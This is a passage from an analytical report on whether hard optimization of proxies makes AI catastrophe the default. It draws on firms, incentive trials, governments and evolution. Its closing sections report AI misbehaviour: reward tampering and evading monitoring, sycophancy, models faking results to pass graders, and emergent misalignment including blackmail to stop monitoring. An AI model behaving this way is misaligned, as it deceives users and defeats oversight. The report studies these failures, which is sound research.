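Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. They start from the observation that training never delivers exactly what its objective asks for. The shortfall is the sum of three errors, none of them negative:

- approximation error, because the model can't represent the ideal solution,
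- estimation error, because the training data are a finite sample of the situations the model will meet,
- optimization error, because training stops before it finds the best available solution.

They add that even a perfectly trained model would have the wrong objective, because human preferences are vague, vary with context and may not form a coherent goal at all. On this view, a gap between what the developer intended and what the system does is unavoidable.

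This is convincing, but a gap is only a reason to expect benign failure, and not all of the errors push towards overoptimization. Early stopping, for example, is one of the causes of optimization error that Maier and colleagues mention, and also one of the remedies they recommend. A system that falls short of maximizing its proxy is not the exact maximizer that the bit bound requires.

Maier and colleagues use results from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi to show how a gap between proxy and goal can lead to harm. They treat stronger training as selecting a smaller and smaller top fraction of the models that training could produce. The danger is then that the gap has a heavier tail than the goal. They think a thin-tailed gap is unlikely, because a proxy for complicated human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and the gap can grow along any of them. They conclude that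 strong failure is "a plausible default".

The tail results alone don't show strong failure, where selection does worse than a random pick, because independent error never has that effect, however heavy its tail. Showing strong failure requires evidence that the error is largest where the goal is least met. Things the proxy leaves unconstrained could produce that pattern if they compete for resources with what it measures, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but this has to be shown for the system in question.

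Maier and colleagues also argue from ignorance. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can check the tails of the gap between it and the proxy. Without a mathematical description of that gap, they say, we can't distinguish it from the gaps that lead to Goodhart failure. That is true, but we can't distinguish it from the gaps that don't lead to failure either. This argument also proves too much. If not knowing the tails were enough to make strong failure the default, it would also be the default for a school district that uses test scores, since nobody can write down the tails of that gap either.

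Kovarik (2024) discusses the difficulty more neutrally. A model rich enough to test whether AI could cause human extinction might be so complex that formal evaluation is extremely hard, and current methods might miss the relevant dynamics whether or not the risk is real. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly note that research on specification errors can establish particular ways of failing but can't, by itself, establish a probability of extinction. In practice, people tend to drop these hedges. Maier and Maier's forum summary of *Take Goodhart Seriously* turns the plausible default into the claim that pushing optimization too far "likely leads to catastrophic Goodhart failures".

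The argument works better if "default" means what we assume until shown otherwise. Engineers treat an untested bridge as unsafe without predicting that it will collapse. If losing control of an AI system can't be undone, it may be reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to optimize further, even if the chance of disaster is modest. Schools don't need such a strict rule because their failures can mostly be repaired. This version of the argument doesn't prove too much, but its conclusion is weaker, since it supports caution about irreversible steps without showing that any particular proposal would fail.

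It also leaves open where the limit should go. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But a margin has to be measured from the breaking point, and their main premise is that nobody can locate that point in advance. A limit set without some estimate of it could be far too strict or come too late. Neth suggests that where people can at least tell whether things are getting better or worse, they could stop when the true goal starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. This means passing the breaking point to find it, which is acceptable only if the early losses are small and visible and the system can still be switched off.

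## People and firms as counterexamples

If nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will break, the experience of those who have long pursued proxies becomes important evidence. Firms are the usual example, and Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) bases an argument on them.

Grace first sets out the case for AI catastrophe. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe, and enough of these systems could take control of the future from people. She then makes the same case about corporations. Pursuing goals is useful to a corporation, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals that people have. A corporation that only maximizes revenue might do well for a while, then gather enough influence to raise revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Corporations also have far more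 resources and ability than any individual. A couple of steps don't carry over, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them. By this reasoning, corporations should take control of the future from people. She accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but hardly anyone thinks those problems will end the human species. She concludes that the case for AI catastrophe "proves too much about corporations".

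Her argument is broader than the objection about proxies, but it can be restated in those terms. The public lets firms seek profit because profit usually tracks something the public wants. A firm that makes things people value at more than they cost to produce will tend to make money. Profit is the proxy U, and public welfare is the true goal V. Firms pursue profit hard, so if every proxy breaks when something optimizes it hard enough, a disaster should follow. But firms have pursued profit for centuries, and the world has survived.

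A defender of the objection will answer that firms, unlike AI systems, are made of people, or aren't smart enough, or don't act coherently enough. Grace anticipates all three answers and replies that the original argument then "needs to make reference to these things", so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. This is a fair demand, since each difference is a further premise that needs evidence.

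People have drawn other conclusions from the same comparison. Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are already artificial intelligent agents. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, and wanted better ways to make corporations behave responsibly. Robert Miles notes in his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that people who accept the analogy tend to split along political lines, with some concluding that corporations need much tighter control.

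### Paying for a measure

Economists have tested how well proxies hold up under ordinary pressure by paying randomly chosen teachers based on their pupils' test scores.

The largest trial here, Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), covered 500 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' gains. In another 100, all teachers in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average gain. Another 200 schools received an extra teacher or a cash grant, and the last 100 carried on as before. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores, excluding the first five points in the first year. It came to about 3% of a typical teacher's annual pay.

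After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. The average of the two gains would move the median pupil up about nine percentile points. The bonus schools also did better than the schools that got extra resources, at about three quarters of the cost.

Teachers earned no bonus for science and social studies, so they could have neglected those subjects, but pupils in the bonus schools did significantly better in them too. The tests also included questions that presented familiar skills in unfamiliar forms, so that drilling on textbook exercises would help less. The working-paper version, Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), reports gains on both these and the routine questions.

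The scheme succeeded partly because of its design. Muralidharan and Sundararaman knew of earlier schemes in which teachers had gamed the rules, for example by concentrating on pupils just below a pass mark. They paid for the average gain of all pupils, so every pupil's gain counted. A pupil who took the first test and missed the last one was counted as having made no progress, and in the second year as having dropped five points. Outside teams ran the tests, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally the same day. The experimenters had therefore blocked in advance most of the easy ways to raise U without raising V.

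A trial in Kenya shows what teachers do when they still have an easy way to raise the measure. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 schools in two western districts. A Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random, if their pupils did well on the district exams. The prizes were suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's pay, or roughly 2% to 4% of a year's. By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula used to award the prizes.

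About two thirds of that gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. The charity had wanted to stop teachers from pushing weak pupils out, so it gave every absent pupil a score of 15 in most subjects, below the 25 that a pupil would probably get by guessing. A teacher could raise the average just by persuading pupils to turn up. The share who sat the exam rose by seven percentage points, but no fewer pupils dropped out of school.

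Scores on the government exam itself rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant. On a separate exam with no prizes attached, the estimated effect was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.11. Teachers came to school no more often than before, but they held more test-preparation sessions. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but their pupils' reports showed no difference. A year after the prizes ended, the lead on the formula had disappeared.

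The Kenyan result is close to weak failure, since the score rose and learning, as far as anyone could tell, did not. Pupils may still have learned slightly more, because the difference between the two exams is not statistically significant, and nothing suggests that they learned less. The Indian result shows no failure at the level of pressure the experimenters applied. The bonuses were of similar size in the two countries, so their size doesn't explain the different results.

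Stronger pressure produced a more mixed result in English hospitals, as Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001 the government published star ratings for each hospital and ambulance service, based mainly on a few targets, and managers of poorly rated services could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this a regime of "targets and terror". The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Wales had no star ratings, and its reported waiting times did not improve in the same way.

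Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some altered the recorded times to meet the target. Other improvements harmed patients the targets didn't cover. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinicians estimated that 25 people lost vision over two years as a result.

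The failure was benign for most emergency patients, whose waits probably got shorter, though by less than the figures suggested. It was strong and irreversible for the follow-up patients in Bristol, though far too small to be a catastrophe. Bevan and Hood could not judge the policy as a whole, because the government had not audited the data systematically and had no good measure of what the targets left out.

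These cases refute the claim that every proxy breaks under the optimization people actually apply, unless "breaks" means only that the measure overstates the gain. They don't show that proxies are usually safe, since people had often put effort into protecting the measures that seemed to work.

### Why a weak incentive can be the best one

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained much of this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), before any of these trials took place. They asked how much an employer should pay for results when a job has several parts and only some can be measured. Paying teachers for test scores was one of their main examples.

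Suppose a teacher divides effort between measured work, such as maths exercises, and unmeasured work, such as encouraging curiosity. An extra hour of measured work is worth B₁ to the school, and an extra hour of unmeasured work is worth B₂. Teachers do some of both without a bonus, because they like parts of the job or care about the pupils. When the bonus draws a teacher into one more hour of measured work, they drop s hours of unmeasured work. In simplified notation, the best bonus for each hour's worth of results is

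α = (B₁ − s·B₂) / (1 + R),

where R is zero or more and grows with the noise in the measure and the teacher's dislike of risky pay. The numerator is the value of what the bonus buys, minus the value of what it displaces. The table sets B₁ to 1 and R to 0.

| Value of an hour of unmeasured work (B₂) | Unmeasured hours lost per extra measured hour (s) | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
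| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the school should pay a flat salary even though it has an accurate measure of part of the job. In the fourth, it would do best to discourage the measured work. In the last row, the measured work helps the unmeasured work, as when children who read better also do better at science. The Indian result looks like this last case.

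The model also explains why the same bonus can do good in one place and harm in another. Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a version in which teachers choose between good teaching and drilling. Suppose an hour of drilling raises scores twice as much as an hour of good teaching but produces only a fifth of the learning. Suppose also that a bonus leads every teacher to drill for 40 hours a week. Test scores then rise whether teachers previously taught for 30 hours or for 5, but learning falls from 30 units to 8 in the first case and rises from 5 to 8 in the second.

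One survey found that a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer than half were teaching, so there was little good teaching for a bonus to displace. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also suspect that ordinary teaching in India is already close to exam preparation, which makes drilling less of a loss. But idle time doesn't guarantee a gain. About a fifth of the Kenyan teachers were also absent on a typical day, and the prizes there led to more exam coaching but no better attendance.

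The model assumes that the employer knows roughly what the bonus will displace, which is often hard to know. Still, it predicts that if much of a job is hard to measure, a firm should pay mostly a fixed salary and leave the rest to judgement. Most firms do this with most of their employees. A firm may pursue profit eagerly as a whole while avoiding strong pressure on the measures it uses inside. If so, it survives partly because of this restraint, and its survival is weaker evidence than it seems that hard optimization of a proxy is safe.

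### What the objection would have to add

Defenders of the objection most often say that firms haven't ruined the world because their abilities are limited. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers because the work divides into thousands of parts. But a firm the size of Microsoft that took up the board game Go in 2010 would have done little better than its best player, because picking a good move doesn't divide that way. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against a team of people from around the world. Corporate strategy seems to be more like Go than like aircraft design. Firms are often strategically dumber than their smartest employee, and adding people doesn't make them think faster. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly places firms closest to what the philosopher Nick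 Bostrom calls "collective" superintelligence, as opposed to superior speed or quality of thought.

This suggests the premise that the AI system will be much better than any organization at finding new ways to raise its proxy. It fits the earlier model, in which a crude proxy stays useful until an optimizer becomes able to separate valued things from one another. The word "much" is necessary. Grace argues that people owe most of their power to knowledge and coordination that they share with others. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system somewhat smarter than one person might therefore be less powerful than many existing firms. With this premise, the objection applies only above some level of ability, which nobody has identified.

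A second explanation is that a firm consists of people, who mostly want the same things as everyone else. Tobacco companies sold products they knew to be deadly, but as Arbital points out, their employees would still have balked at a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. People in a firm also have different interests. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because they would go to prison while the shareholders kept most of the money.

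To use this explanation, the objection must assume that nothing inside the AI system will hold it back the way reluctant employees hold back a firm. Whether that is true depends on what the system learned in training. The explanation also becomes weaker as firms rely less on people. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines the extreme case, in which automation reaches the corporations themselves as well as their workers. The economy then resembles a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources. Such a firm would pursue the same profit as before, with no one inside to object. If firms are safe because of their people, we can infer little from their record about firms without people.

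Firms also face laws, as well as rivals, customers, trading partners and voters who are roughly as clever as they are. If a firm cheats, these groups can usually respond in time. The corresponding premise about AI is that nothing outside the system will hold it in check, perhaps because it acts faster than anyone can react or has become far stronger than everyone else.

People disagree about whether new AI systems might keep each other in check, so that the ability needed to escape control rises as AI systems become more capable. A commenter on a reply to Grace compares AI systems with soldiers. A soldier today can do far more damage than a soldier with a sword could, but still can't take over even a small city alone. A coup needs many soldiers to cooperate in secret, and many coups fail for that reason. But copies of one AI model have much more in common than soldiers do, and may cooperate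 more easily. Competition can also make things worse, since a firm that refuses to exploit a loophole may lose its market to a firm that exploits it.

Finally, people change measures that stop working. Legislators tax pollution or ban it, which changes what a firm has to do to make a profit. Even the short Indian trial changed its penalty for absent pupils after the first year. The objection would need the premise that nobody will correct the AI system's proxy in time. For an ordinary firm, "in time" can mean decades. Tobacco companies sold cigarettes for a long time before governments restricted them, and millions of people died early, but societies were still able to act.

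With these additions, the objection no longer applies to firms. It now concerns a system that is far more able than any organization, has nothing inside or around it to stop it, and pursues a proxy that nobody fixes in time. Most people would agree that such a system is dangerous, but that conclusion depends mostly on the claims about ability and control, and rather little on the claim that every proxy breaks.

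Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, build one of these differences into the argument, as Grace had asked. Her version concerns AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. They argue instead that people will keep building more capable systems, because some of what people want is very hard to achieve and because competition makes goals harder to achieve. For example, a campaign that wants to win an election needs a better system once its opponent has a good one. At some point these systems would be able to overpower humanity. Corporations can't keep growing more powerful than everyone else in a comparable way, because they employ a small share of humanity, and their employees only partly share the firm's goals and are hard to coordinate.

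Jenner and Treutlein do think that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but much more slowly than AI is improving. They also acknowledge that the danger may never arrive if developers can notice each failure and fix it before building the next system. They expect this process to break down too early, either because the failures are hard to see or because methods that work at one level of ability suddenly stop working at the next. They may be right, but the history of firms can't confirm or refute this forecast.

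Other critics reject the comparison's starting point. Some commenters on Grace's essay note that corporations are building advanced AI, so their pursuit of profit may yet lead to the outcome that her parallel assumes is absurd. Another critic says that people can't be combined into superintelligent corporations, but that if they could, someone would need to get the corporation's values right first. He accepts the parallel argument but denies that it applies to any existing corporation.

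### Governments

Corporations are also a convenient example, because they are not the most powerful organizations people have built. One reply to Grace argues that the record should include governments, such as those of the United States and China. Governments built nuclear arsenals that many people think could devastate humanity, and have apparently come close to using them several times. Corporations may look safer partly because governments don't let them keep nuclear weapons. Some governments have also seized enormous power and done terrible harm with it. No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever, though technology might change that.

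This weakens the claim that the parallel argument leads to an obviously false conclusion. It doesn't directly support the objection about proxies, because wars and arsenals mostly don't come from someone optimizing a measure. But a measure did contribute to one of the worst disasters of the last century, the famine during China's Great Leap Forward. From 1958, local officials competed to report record harvests. The state took grain according to those reports, leaving many villages with too little to eat, and tens of millions of people died. The famine had other causes, including policies that cut the real harvest, but the false figures helped turn a shortage into mass starvation.

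By this report's definitions, that was a catastrophe, and it took no more than human ability. The other checks on the list were missing. Officials who told the truth risked punishment, no court or rival party could overrule the leadership, and the government was slow to correct the figures. Comparing firms with governments therefore suggests that outside checks and timely correction matter a great deal, and that explanations based only on limited ability are incomplete. It also suggests that a bad proxy could do enormous harm even in a system that isn't superhuman, if the system had a government's power and nobody could contradict it.

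### Human drives as proxies for reproduction

The other side's favourite example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it did so by giving them drives that used to lead to descendants, such as the desire for sex, food and status and affection for children. Reproduction is natural selection's goal only figuratively, but if we treat it as V and the drives as U, people are optimizers who now pursue U in ways that don't increase V. For example, contraception lets them have sex without having children. By United Nations estimates, the average number of births per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to a little over two today, and more than half of all countries are now below the level that keeps a population stable.

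As in the earlier examples, the size of the failure depends on the baseline. Ten thousand years ago there were probably a few million people, and now there are more than eight billion. Measured by living descendants, cleverly pursuing crude drives has been a huge success, and the failure so far is benign. If the population peaked at 10 billion and women then had 1.5 children on average, it would still take about 23 generations, or more than 600 years, to fall back to five million. The drives may also change in that time, because people who strongly want children will have more of them and will pass on part of that desire.

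That seems to help those who think the objection proves too much. They often also take comfort from the fact that people are doing well, but this gets the roles wrong. In the analogy, people correspond to the AI system, and reproduction corresponds to what the designers wanted. People who choose small families are content with the result, as a misaligned AI system might be with its own. A designer who cared only about descendants would see a system that served the goal well while it was weak, then invented a way around it once it became capable. Nobody could have found this by studying people before contraception, which makes it an extremal effect.

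The example supports the objector on whether proxies and goals diverge, and the critics on how bad the divergence has been so far. It is weaker evidence about AI training than either side tends to assume. Natural selection acted directly on reproduction, not on a proxy for it, so the case is mainly about what a system comes to want when selection targets the right thing. Natural selection also can't look inside a brain, foresee contraception or change a drive within a generation, whereas a developer can test a system in new situations and change it.

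### Other people's values

The objection also applies to the people who make it. No two people have exactly the same values. If a small difference between U and V is enough to make the best world according to U worthless according to V, then your neighbour's best world may be worthless to you, and you should fear a powerful neighbour as much as a misaligned AI system.

Joe Carlsmith raises this worry in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). He uses "deep atheism" for Yudkowsky's view that neither nature nor intelligence will produce anything good unless someone with the right values steers it. Carlsmith asks why that distrust should apply only to machines. If values are so fragile that almost any imperfect copy leads to a worthless future, then other humans, given enough power and time to reflect, look like imperfect copies too. He also worries that someone who believes this has a reason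 to distrust everyone else's influence over the future and to want control for themselves.

We can see that corporations haven't destroyed the world, but nobody has ever optimized the whole future according to one person's values. A defender of the objection can therefore accept that doing so would be terrible for everybody else. That conclusion is unwelcome, but we don't know it to be false, and plenty of people would be alarmed if any one person had unlimited power, even someone they liked.

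The defender can also say that people differ from one another in a less dangerous way than an AI system would differ from people. Jenner and Treutlein distinguish two kinds of small difference. In the first, U and V are never more than ε apart in any possible world. The best world by U is then at most 2ε worse, by V, than V's best world, because it scores at least as high on U as V's best world does, and switching from V to U and back changes the value by at most ε each way. Differences of this kind do little harm however hard anyone optimizes. The dangerous kind is a proxy that is nearly perfect in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few others. Their example is an AI system that hacks the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. They think human disagreements are mostly of the harmless kind, since everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they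 knew about them.

That is true of the sensors, but other cases are less clear. Somebody who believes that only suffering matters agrees with their neighbours about curing diseases and feeding children. But given total power, they might prefer to end all life painlessly so that nobody would ever suffer again. This enormous disagreement would appear only in a choice that nobody faces. Nobody knows how many human differences are like this, because ordinary life rarely reveals them.

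Grace uses the variety of human values to argue in the other direction. If people would still disagree after unlimited reflection, then "human values" is a region rather than a point, and an AI system whose values fell inside it would be no worse, on average, than another person deciding the future. She adds that a wider range of values is tolerable as long as incentives keep behaviour in line, since most cruel people do little harm when harm would have consequences for them. She grants that this wider range probably shrinks as an agent becomes more capable. The system's power then matters even if its values are as good as a typical person's. People can ordinarily live with neighbours whose values they dislike because no neighbour gets to decide everything.

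## Trained AI models as counterexamples

Critics of the objection can also point to existing AI systems. Companies that build chatbots first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to score well on proxies. Some scores come from reward models, and others come from test suites that run the model's code and check its output. This further training makes the models useful as assistants, and in the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If optimizing these proxies did more harm than good, people would prefer the raw text predictors, but hardly anyone does.

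The models are therefore counterexamples to the in-use claim, unless "breaks" means only benign failure. They are weaker evidence about fixed proxies, because developers keep repairing the proxies they train on. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) mentions developers who patched their training tasks as models found loopholes, and others who wrote detailed rubrics for the models that judge answers. Companies also choose which versions to release, so the public rarely sees the worst results.

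The objection's third premise also assumes that the trained models optimize the proxy, and it is unclear whether they do. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model so that it scores higher on U, but the finished model may or may not have learned to try to score well on U.

### Being shaped by a reward and seeking it

The alignment researcher Alex Turner draws this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, rewarding an action makes the thoughts and habits behind it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its training has not made it want to press the button. It may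 also foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default.

Turner rejects the argument that models selected for high reward should want reward. He says it "would prove too much", since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that want it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with the reward. If agents get a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, agents that want the reward, the goal or red objects will all do equally well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026)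 cites an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right.

If Turner is right, useful models aren't evidence that a proxy survives when a capable agent pursues it, because the models aren't pursuing it. But the objector also can't assume that a system trained on U will optimize U very hard.

Turner limits his claim to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without teaching it to predict rewards and plan for them. Critics answer that people plan when they make important decisions, that any very capable AI system will too, and that a system which picks the action with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward. Turner accepts that some algorithms would do this in theory. One textbook method works backwards from each reward to every situation that could lead to it, and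 an agent that ran it to completion would cross the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough. He thinks this theoretical result is irrelevant in practice, because no real agent explores as thoroughly as the method requires, and one that tried every action once would soon die.

The robot example also assumes that the agent knows nothing about rewards when training starts. Language models have been trained on text about rewards, AI training and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

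Reward-seeking is hard to test for, because a model may write good code whether it wants good code or a high score. Some models mention graders in their written reasoning, but a model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research therefore give models contrasting beliefs about what the grader prefers and measure whether behaviour changes with the belief. A model that cares only about the task should behave the same under both beliefs.

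Two experiments at the AI company Anthropic had different results. In the earlier one, researchers tried to lead a version of its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, and Claude edited it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. In 2026, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of the company's real training tasks with known loopholes. In simulated tests, the resulting model tampered with its reward, attacked other computer systems without permission and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers concluded that it seemed to seek reward on whatever task it was doing. They found no sign that it sought reward beyond that task or tried to preserve itself, and it behaved well when nothing in the situation suggested a score.

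So a language model can become something close to a reward optimizer. But the researchers chose the tasks for their loopholes, and the result doesn't show how often this happens when developers try to remove loopholes.

### Whether good values must survive a search for their errors

Turner also argues that the optimizer's curse is severe for systems that try to get a high score from some measure of good plans, but not for systems that have acquired roughly the right values and use them to decide what to do.

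He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise the child to care about working hard, or to care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If the child cares about her judgement, good behaviour depends on her being right about every plan the child can think of, including plans to deceive her. A child who cares about the work itself has no reason to make idleness look like work. This child will also avoid lines of thought that seem likely to end in self-deception, because self-deception would mean less work done.

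On this view, values don't have to be exact either. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small habits connected with them. If they lost the habit of salivating at the word "sweets", they would still like sweets, and wouldn't start pursuing some distorted version of them. People also consider only a few plans at a time. Someone choosing between three research projects might reject the best one because they were in a bad mood when they thought about it, but they would lose little.

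One critic, another alignment researcher, replied that this assumes the hard part, instilling the values with imperfect rewards, is already done. Suppose developers want a system that makes diamonds but accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, or for thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks. It may end up filling the universe with clear quartz. A value aimed at the wrong thing is a much worse problem than a missing habit. Likewise, the mother might raise a child who values difficult tasks, enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Considering only three plans doesn't help much if the process that produced them was already searching for the wrong thing.

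The critic also doubts that pursuing a value differs so much from pursuing a score. Suppose a system that values diamonds runs so many factories that a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth a lot, and it finds a cheaper process that adds a few impurities. It is unclear whether the product is still diamond. The search for efficiency keeps leading the system to borderline cases like this one, where its concept of diamond is least reliable. Turner answers that this system aims to judge such cases correctly, while a system that pursues a high score benefits when the grader gets them wrong.

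That answer holds for mistakes that the system itself would regard as mistakes. But the system has no reason of its own to avoid exploiting the difference between what it means by "diamond" and what its developers mean. Turner's argument does remove one severe form of pressure, in which a clever system deliberately looks for flaws in the measure. But the system's own values remain a proxy for what the developers want, and a powerful system would optimize the world for those values. Jenner and Treutlein's distinction implies that the harm would depend on whether the values are slightly off everywhere or badly wrong in a few cases.

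### A reward that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but by OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

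Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results and user response. None of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

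The user trial was a poor check on this fault because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. Outputs that exploit a proxy's error will tend to pass a check that shares that error. The expert testers' unease was harder to quantify, but it came from a different source and was more accurate.

OpenAI went back to the old version within days, which implies that the update was worse than no update. That makes it a strong failure if the old version is the baseline, but the updated model was probably still a great improvement over the raw text predictor. Going back couldn't undo anything people had done on the updated model's advice.

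### Cheating on visible tests

Models exploit people's reactions through sycophancy. They also exploit tests, a behavior researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count a model as gaming a specification when it scores highly on an evaluation by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. They built eight settings in which models could do this, four of which work as follows.

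| Setting | What earns a high score | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Good ratings from customers | It sends the rating link less often to hostile customers than to friendly ones |
| Data entry | An answer in the right format for every task | It invents an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Sales | Reaching a quarterly quota | It records a sale that doesn't qualify |
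| Programming | Passing every test, one of which is wrong | It writes code that gives the wrong output the test expects |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles and found that the file for one was empty. It read the scoring code, saw that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary for the empty file.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. They also compared four pairs of models in which the developer had trained the second from the first with more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because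 much of the reasoning training had used programming tasks.

Greater ability explains part of this. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. More reasoning at the time of use had a smaller effect. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

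These failures are often weak. An invented summary raises the score but gives the user nothing of value. Some are strong, because a false record that the user isn't told about can be worse than an empty one. The rates don't transfer to ordinary use, since the settings were designed to make cheating easy and several of the models are now more than a year old. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had reported similar behaviour in realistic software engineering tasks in 2025, mainly from OpenAI's o3.

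Better proxies and clearer instructions reduce gaming but don't eliminate it. Models gamed much less when they could decline a task they couldn't complete, or when the instructions explicitly ruled out a particular exploit. The gap between Grok 4 and the Claude models also suggests that the rate depends on developers' choices, not only on capability. The evidence points to reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes raising the rate of cheating, and to repairing the tasks lowering it. Nobody knows which effect will be larger as models become better at finding loopholes that their developers have missed.

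### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Late in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. Nobody had rewarded the models for any of these behaviors. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment.

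Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with a different model, Meta's Llama‑3.3‑70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, and told it about ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in many simulated conversations and two staged scenarios. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The models that cheated became more misaligned, while those that never learned to cheat did not.

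Anthropic's researchers had found that if the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow. This technique, called inoculation prompting, also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the setup.

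When inoculation works, it supports part of Turner's argument. The models trained with and without inoculation had the same tasks and the same score, and both learned to exploit the score, but they behaved very differently elsewhere. What a model learns from a proxy therefore depends on both the score and how the model understands the behaviour that earns it. A developer can't infer how badly a trained model will behave just from knowing that the proxy was flawed.

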